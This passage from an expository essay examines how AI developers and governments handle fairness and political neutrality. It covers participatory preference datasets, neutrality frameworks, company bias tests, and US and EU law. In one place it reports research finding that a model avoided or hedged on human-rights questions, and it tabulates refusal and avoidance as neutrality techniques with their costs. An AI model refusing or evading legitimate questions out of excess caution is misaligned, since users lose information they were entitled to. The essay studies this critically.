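Developers of general models can at least ask many individuals. In 2022 Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, in which software learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a new post. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, four of them Black, and the system predicts that jury's verdict. When practitioners chose their own juries, 14 per cent of the classifications changed. The method makes explicit the choice of whose judgments count, which majority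 voting hides, but the developer still picks the jury. The jurors are also only predictions of people, so they cannot object to how their votes are used.

For the PRISM dataset of 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can see who disagreed with whom.

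In 2025, researchers at Meta and elsewhere released the Community Alignment dataset. They had surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. Raters who compare such answers may therefore find none that reflects their values. If someone asks whether to take a job abroad and all four answers recommend following personal ambition, a rater who puts family duty first can't express that by choosing among them, and a reward model trained on the choices won't learn it. To address this, the researchers prompted a model to write answers that reflected different values, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons.

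These datasets preserve disagreement, but a company that trains on them still has to decide whose preferences its model will follow. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, ranked four answers to each of up to 20 prompts. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that some of that agreement may come from the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than from the rules.

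The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned some of them into proposed changes, which it reviewed internally. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants also supported more tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, which participants had also supported.

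Those may well be sensible decisions. Participants had judged each behaviour in isolation, so someone who approved of erotica hadn't necessarily thought about children using the same chatbot. But in these examples, OpenAI did what the public wanted only when that meant clarifying its existing rules rather than changing them. OpenAI also didn't check its final proposals with the participants. The changes it announced were to its written rules, and changing those doesn't by itself change how a model behaves.

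OpenAI left disagreement among the participants for later work. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) examines this disagreement using other answers from the same survey. Participants had rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The full version of the dataset keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including criteria that contradict each other. A shorter "core" version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion that the response should give relevant Islamic context and another that it should avoid religious commentary unless the user wants it, but the core version includes neither.

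Averaging can also hide strong objections. If 70 people rate a criterion 6 and 30 people rate it −10, the average is 1.2, so the criterion counts as something the model should do.

Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on new answers. The full version agreed with the crowd's average ranking in 75 per cent of comparisons and the core version in 76 per cent, so leaving out the conflicts did not seem to reduce agreement with the average. This test can't show what the core version lost, because averaging the rankings hides people's disagreements. When predicting one person's choice between two answers, both versions were right only a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A developer could instead look for answers that opposing political sides both approve of, but this gives no guidance where no such answer exists.

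### Who speaks for a group, and who asks the questions?

About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, leaving an average of roughly 37 people for each of the other 18 countries. A sample of that size, limited to people who read English, is not enough to represent the views of a country such as Japan.

A community organisation has a better claim, because its members know where to complain. Still, only two or three language specialists review each version of Te Hiku's speech recogniser. Their organisation answers to the tribes of the Far North, although volunteers from around the country have contributed recordings. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò warns that the members of a marginalised group who are invited to take part in decisions are often its most advantaged. Deferring to them can feel just while doing little for the rest of the group.

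The person who writes the questions may have more influence than anyone who answers them. OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants could pick their favorite of four replies but could not say which subjects the survey should have covered. People in the PRISM study could at least raise their own subjects.

In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder. On the middle rungs, officials consult people but promise them nothing, and at the top, citizens have real control. OpenAI's survey belongs in the middle and Te Hiku near the top. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 of "participation-washing", in which a company uses people's involvement to make a product look more legitimate than it is. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing that it had turned down some of what people wanted, since a company that only wanted good publicity could have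 reported just the 80 per cent figure.

Giving people more influence usually takes more time. Te Hiku's engineers and language specialists meet to discuss each new version of a single speech recogniser. OpenAI tried two ways of turning opinions into rules, one led by a researcher and one fully automated. The researcher inferred that people would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method did not make this inference. OpenAI says the researcher-led method won't work well with many more people, so the larger surveys it hopes to run will probably have to rely more on software to interpret what people meant.

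### Deciding not to build

Consultation often begins after someone has decided to build the system. Zajko points out that a world without bias could be one in which lenders prey on everybody equally. A fairer version of a harmful product is still harmful, and the people it affects may not want it built at all.

The Algorithmic Justice League's audits led several companies to make face recognition more accurate for darker-skinned women. The group later joined others in opposing any police use of the technology, and *Algorithmic Reparation* credits the campaign with a series of bans and pauses by companies and legislatures. Better accuracy would reduce wrongful arrests, but it would also make it easier for the police to track people they already watch too closely.

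People sometimes stop a system that they were not consulted about. *Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) gives the example of the algorithm that England's exam regulator used to grade students in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled A-level exams. The algorithm marked down students from poorer schools, though its defenders called it fair and objective. The government abandoned the grades within days, after students protested in the streets.

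Refusing to build something can also do harm. If Te Hiku hadn't built its speech recogniser, it would still be transcribing its archive by hand, and speakers of Māori would have to rely on whatever foreign companies chose to offer them. A right to refuse also does little for people who can't enforce it. Te Hiku can withhold its recordings, but a defendant can't stop a court from buying a risk tool and has to hope that a judge or legislature will.

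## What do developers and governments mean by a neutral model?

Companies advertise their chatbots as neutral, and governments have started to demand neutrality by law, but they don't all mean the same thing. They may mean that a model sticks to the facts on record, applies the same rule to everybody, makes decisions that turn out similarly for different groups, or is balanced between political sides. A model can meet any of these standards and fail the others.

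### Approximating neutrality

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political views over others, and argues that nobody can fully achieve it. Anyone who aims at neutrality already favours values such as tolerance. Moving to the middle of the spectrum doesn't solve the problem, because moderates hold political positions too. Staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Practical obstacles include slanted training text and raters. A language model's answers are also partly random, so a model that is balanced on average can still be slanted in a particular conversation.

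The practical obstacles may shrink as methods improve, and the point about moderates is an objection only to equating neutrality with the centre. Fisher and colleagues also accept that a more modest neutrality may be possible. A company could justify its rules without claiming that any one way of life is best, as long as people accept that this approach is itself based on tolerance.

They take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it:

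| Applies to | Technique | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines the question | People may not learn useful facts, such as their legal rights |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related facts but no direct answer | Users get frustrated, and the choice of facts can carry a slant |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
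| One answer | Output transparency | The model labels its answer as slanted | A labelled answer can still sway people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Everyone gets the same answer, and similar topics get similar treatment | No personal advice |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own slant | Users hear fewer opposing views |
| One system | System transparency | The developer publishes the model's known slants | People who know of a slant can still be influenced by it |
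| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different slants compete | Contradictory answers, and more room for misinformation |

The list includes both giving everyone the same answer and telling each user what they already think, so "more neutral" can't mean moving in a single direction. The formula for diversity is also loose, because it requires only that the variance of different models' answers exceed some threshold. A market whose models ranged only from the centre to the far left could meet it.

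Fisher and colleagues then decided which technique suited each kind of question and checked which ones four models used. For contested political opinions they wanted several viewpoints, and GPT-4o gave them 99.3 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side in 20.8 per cent of its answers. For questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the researchers wanted a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet offered several viewpoints in 68.8 per cent of cases and avoided the question in 16.7 per cent, which they considered too cautious. Most readers will probably agree, but some governments dispute those rights. The researchers had to decide which questions were open before they could measure a model's neutrality.

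### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) starts from an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which conversations with language models moved people's voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. Training models to have no effect on anyone's vote would reward them for hiding good arguments, or even for lying, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. Stray concludes that a shift in opinion isn't evidence of bias by itself, because it matters how the model caused it.

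Stray's alternative is "maximum equal approval". On a controversial topic, a model should give an answer that equal shares of people on each side approve of, with those shares as large as possible. Approving means saying that the answer fairly includes your view. Neuman's "view from everywhere" relies on a model to combine perspectives, whereas Stray would ask actual people.

This differs from giving the midpoint answer. Suppose a state has a minimum wage of $10 and its residents are arguing about raising it to $20. These approval rates are invented:

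| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for $20 | 80% | 20% |
| Recommends $15 | 35% | 35% |
| Declines to answer | 25% | 25% |
| Gives the best case for each side | 68% | 66% |

The two sides approve of the $15 answer at equal rates, but only because it disappoints them equally. It is also a position of its own. Stray's method would choose the last answer, although the two sides' approval rates for it differ slightly.

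The formal version explains why. Call the two sides' approval of an answer s₁ and s₂. An answer is on the "Pareto frontier" if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The method picks the answer on that frontier with the smallest gap:

y* = the answer on the frontier that minimises |s₁ − s₂|

The $15 answer and the refusal are not on the frontier, because both sides prefer the last answer to either of them. The argument for $20 is on the frontier, but it has a gap of 60 points.

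### A test with 7,434 people

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea on 20 American disputes, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They chose disputes about what the country should do and left out disputes about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, ranging from neutral to strongly charged in either direction. Five models answered each question in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

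Each participant stated a position on four issues, then read one answer on each without knowing which model had written it. They rated seven statements about it, such as "I approve of this AI response", from strongly disagree (scored 0) to strongly agree (scored 1). These are the average approval scores from people on the more conservative and more liberal side of each issue:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
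|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 per cent of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15 per cent. People's approval was only about 0.06 lower on average for a balanced answer than for one that took their side. When the statement was "This AI response is fair", the drop was 2 per cent or less. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent among liberals on moving police funds to social services.

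Four of the five default styles pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's averages for the two groups were nearly equal, but only because it leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. On most issues, another kind of answer pleased both groups more than the default did. Models also did worse when the question was heated, which tests based on carefully worded survey questions would miss.

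Opinions on labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal–conservative divide, so a test that only compares Democrats with Republicans would give the wrong result for some disputes.

Stray and colleagues generously describe the approval as high. On every issue, some kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, on a scale where 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 means "agree". The results apply to kinds of answer, not to individual answers, because each of the 1,600 answers had only about 19 readers. All the readers were Americans recruited online, and they rated replies to somebody else's question. GPT-5.4 wrote all the balanced answers, so the study doesn't show whether another model would have written better ones.

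A deeper problem is that approval depends on what people already believe and on whose approval counts. Used on American voters in 1850, this method would have selected an answer about slavery that slaveholders and abolitionists liked equally, and enslaved people would have had no say. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". Stray and colleagues reply that neutrality exists to keep a source of information trusted by people who disagree, and that not every AI needs to be neutral. That is a good reason to want some chatbots to be neutral in this sense, but it doesn't show that their answers are right.

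### How Anthropic and OpenAI test for political slant

The two companies' published tests use other models, not members of the public, to judge the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair come from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay defending Democrats' healthcare policy and another for an essay defending Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the replies. The main score, for even-handedness, depends on whether both replies are helpful, with similar depth and equally strong evidence. The grader also records whether the model mentions opposing views or refuses the request.

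Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing views most often, but in only 46 per cent of its replies. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Claude ran with standing instructions to be even-handed, among other things, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make a noticeable difference.

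A company's model may favour the company's other models when grading them. When GPT-5 graded a sample, it agreed with Claude about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, whereas human graders in a similar test agreed with one another 85 per cent of the time. Models may agree more because they apply the instructions more carefully, or because they learned from similar text and share its slant. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 and Claude differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

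The standard here is equal treatment of requests from the two sides. That suits essays about values, but it can conflict with accuracy. If a user asks for research supporting a claim and hardly any exists, an honest answer will contain weaker evidence than an answer supporting the opposite claim, and may score lower. Anthropic also wants Claude to be accurate, but this test doesn't measure accuracy.

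OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, written from five political angles. The immigration questions range from a complaint about "racist border militarization" to a claim that the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI derived the grading instructions from its Model Spec, so the test measures how well its models follow the company's idea of objectivity.

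Among the older models, o3 had the worst average bias score, 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal questions produced more bias than strongly charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but that total includes answers about recipes and computer code. If 1 per cent of responses were political, as many as one in a hundred of those could be slanted.

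Passing a company's test doesn't guarantee public approval. In the 2026 survey, liberals and conservatives differed more in their approval of GPT-5.4's default style than of any other default style. Stray and colleagues complain that company tests are proprietary and give few details. That criticism is too harsh on Anthropic, which published its questions and grading instructions.

### The order against "woke AI"

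Companies now have a commercial reason to run these tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its results as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The "truth-seeking" principle requires models to be truthful about factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

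The order therefore combines accuracy with balance between political sides. Its supporters can point to real failures, such as Gemini's images of racially diverse German soldiers. A government is also entitled to want accurate tools for its own staff, and the order doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else.

But the order also names one side's ideas as the main example of dogma. It lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" as parts of diversity, equity and inclusion, which it calls a destructive ideology. Yet whether discrimination helps explain why hospitals spent less on equally ill Black patients is partly a question of fact. A truth-seeking model should be able to answer it from the evidence, but a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to make its model avoid the subject.

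The White House's budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in December 2025, in memorandum M-26-04. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts for language models. They must also obtain basic documents from the seller, such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The rules rely heavily on disclosure, as the order allows, and don't set a passing score on any test of bias. That makes them easier to meet, but leaves each agency to decide what counts as a breach.

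### Do anti-discrimination laws force models to be untruthful?

Another executive order, issued in December 2025, targeted state laws. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the order directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, to address laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models". The order named Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as an example.

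The FTC published its proposal in July 2026. Federal law bans deceptive business practices. The FTC (2026) argues that customers expect AI systems to be objective and accurate, so a company that secretly distorts its model's outputs for ideological ends could be deceiving them. According to a summary reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), complying with a state law would not excuse a company, but it might avoid deceiving customers by being truthful about its model's aims.

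The concern about hidden steering is reasonable. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, points out that people now rely on these systems for financial, legal and medical help, so the systems' integrity is a consumer protection issue.

EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making a government agency the judge of which outputs are accurate enough, and that the FTC can't override state laws that Congress has left in place. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the agency to withdraw the proposal. The law firm ZwillGen argued in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC misunderstands both how companies build AI and what "accurate" means. NCLC, a consumer law centre, denied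 in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* that addressing bias makes a system less accurate.

Whether a fairness requirement makes a model less accurate depends on the case. In the hospital study, changing what the algorithm predicted made it fairer and also better at identifying sick patients. The lender whose estimates are already accurate is a harder case. Raising its estimates for minority applicants until both groups looked equally likely to repay would make those estimates false. But the lender could leave the estimates alone and change whom it approves, for instance by accepting more risk for everyone. Lending to anyone with at least a 70 per cent chance of repaying is a policy, which the lender can change without making its estimate of any applicant's chances false. A law about who gets a loan therefore doesn't have to make a model's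 estimates false, though a badly drafted one might tempt a company to comply by distorting them.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's original 2024 act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment, so the act's standard was partly based on outcomes. The act exempted efforts to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

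Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI act in April 2026, before it took effect. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026) reports that xAI argued an AI model is protected expression. EFF also used the First Amendment against the FTC, so both sides can use free speech to argue against official standards of neutrality. The Justice Department joined xAI's case but based its argument on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the act made companies prevent unintended differences between groups while permitting some discrimination in the name of diversity. This objection assumes that neutrality means equal treatment, whatever the results.

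A federal magistrate judge paused penalties under Colorado's act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, and the state replaced the act in May. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had already repealed the version of the law that the FTC criticised in July.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and education. It drops the duty of care and mostly regulates procedure. Developers must tell their business customers what kinds of data they trained a system on, as far as they know, and when it should not be used. Anyone who gets an unfavourable decision must receive a plain explanation within 30 days. They can also correct false personal data and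 ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be able to overrule the system and must not simply accept its output.

Suppose the accurate lender rejects an applicant in Denver. If its file understates her income, she can have that corrected. But the act doesn't require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores", so if the file is right, she can only ask for a person to review the decision. The act's standard is therefore accuracy to existing records, plus human review. She could still sue under the state's older anti-discrimination law, which covers outcomes in some cases, and a court would divide the fault between the lender and the developer. The act also voids contracts that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination.

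The new law gives businesses a clearer list of duties and usually 60 days to fix a violation, but it no longer requires anyone to try to prevent a system from discriminating. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the attorney general had scheduled a hearing on detailed rules for 26 October, and that enforcement was still suspended because of the suit against the earlier law.

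### The Workday case

Older anti-discrimination laws already apply to software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's hiring platform and got none. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group. She did not decide in either ruling whether the tools discriminate.

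Mobley's case relies on "disparate impact", the doctrine that a practice can be illegal if it disadvantages one group much more than others, even if nobody intended that. If it does, the employer must justify the practice, for example by showing that it predicts job performance, so unequal outcomes can still be legal. Supporters value the doctrine because hidden discrimination is hard to prove in any other way. Critics say it pushes employers towards quotas. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but private suits like Mobley's can continue.

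American employers are not allowed to adjust test scores by race or sex, so they have to fix an unequal result by changing what the tool measures.

Under the "four-fifths rule", regulators often treat it as a warning sign when one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of another's. Ferrara warns that fixed thresholds are unreliable for small groups. If an employer interviews 50 of 100 men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 60 per cent of the men's, and the employer fails the test. Interviewing one more woman would raise that to exactly 80 per cent, enough to pass. Ferrara would test whether a gap is larger than chance could explain, and accept that some groups are too small to judge.

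Equal results can also hide unequal treatment. A tool might give women extra credit for a degree and penalise them more for a career break, so that their average score matches men's. Ferrara proposes examining how much each fact about an applicant contributed to the score. If a second program can predict applicants' sex from those contributions better than chance, the tool is treating men and women differently.

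### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act directly regulates the training data of "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the system's purpose. Developers must also check the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent them.

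Error-free and representative data would help with missing faces or wrong ages, but it wouldn't fix the problem with the hospital's spending records, which were accurate and covered every patient. The duty to look for bias goes further. European law also bans indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. Article 10 therefore starts from accuracy and relies on older law to address outcomes, much as American law does. It sets no limit on the size of a gap and no required measure, so a hospital and a bank can choose different tests, but a developer can't be sure in advance that it has done enough.

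These duties were due to apply from August 2026. After companies complained that the technical standards weren't ready, the EU postponed the duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives developers more time to prepare but leaves job applicants without these protections for another 16 months.

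Article 10 also deals with a conflict between fairness and privacy. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the hospital algorithm's bias only because they knew patients' race, but European privacy law tightly restricts the use of such information. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including artificial data, wouldn't be enough. They can't pass the sensitive data to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. That would help auditors, but people in small minorities may reasonably worry about more companies holding records that identify them as members.

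### Training-data summaries and a draft standard

For general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, the AI Act requires disclosure but sets no standard of neutrality. Developers of models released since August 2025 have to publish a summary of their training data, and those with older models have until August 2027. The Commission's template asks for the main sources, including the largest websites the developer collected text from. Publishers wanted this information to help enforce their copyright. Critics could also see which sites dominate a model's training data, but they couldn't tell from a list of websites that filtering with a word list had deleted a nurse's page about contraception.

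Much of the detail that Article 10 leaves out will come from technical standards. A joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is drafting one, prEN 18283, on concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias. If the EU formally adopts the standard, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. They won't have to follow it, but most will probably prefer doing so to defending a method of their own.

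Engineers are better placed than legislators to say how to measure a gap between two groups, but how large a gap to tolerate, and between which groups, is a political question. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal, that it would leave such value-laden decisions to standards bodies in which consumer and civil rights groups have little influence.
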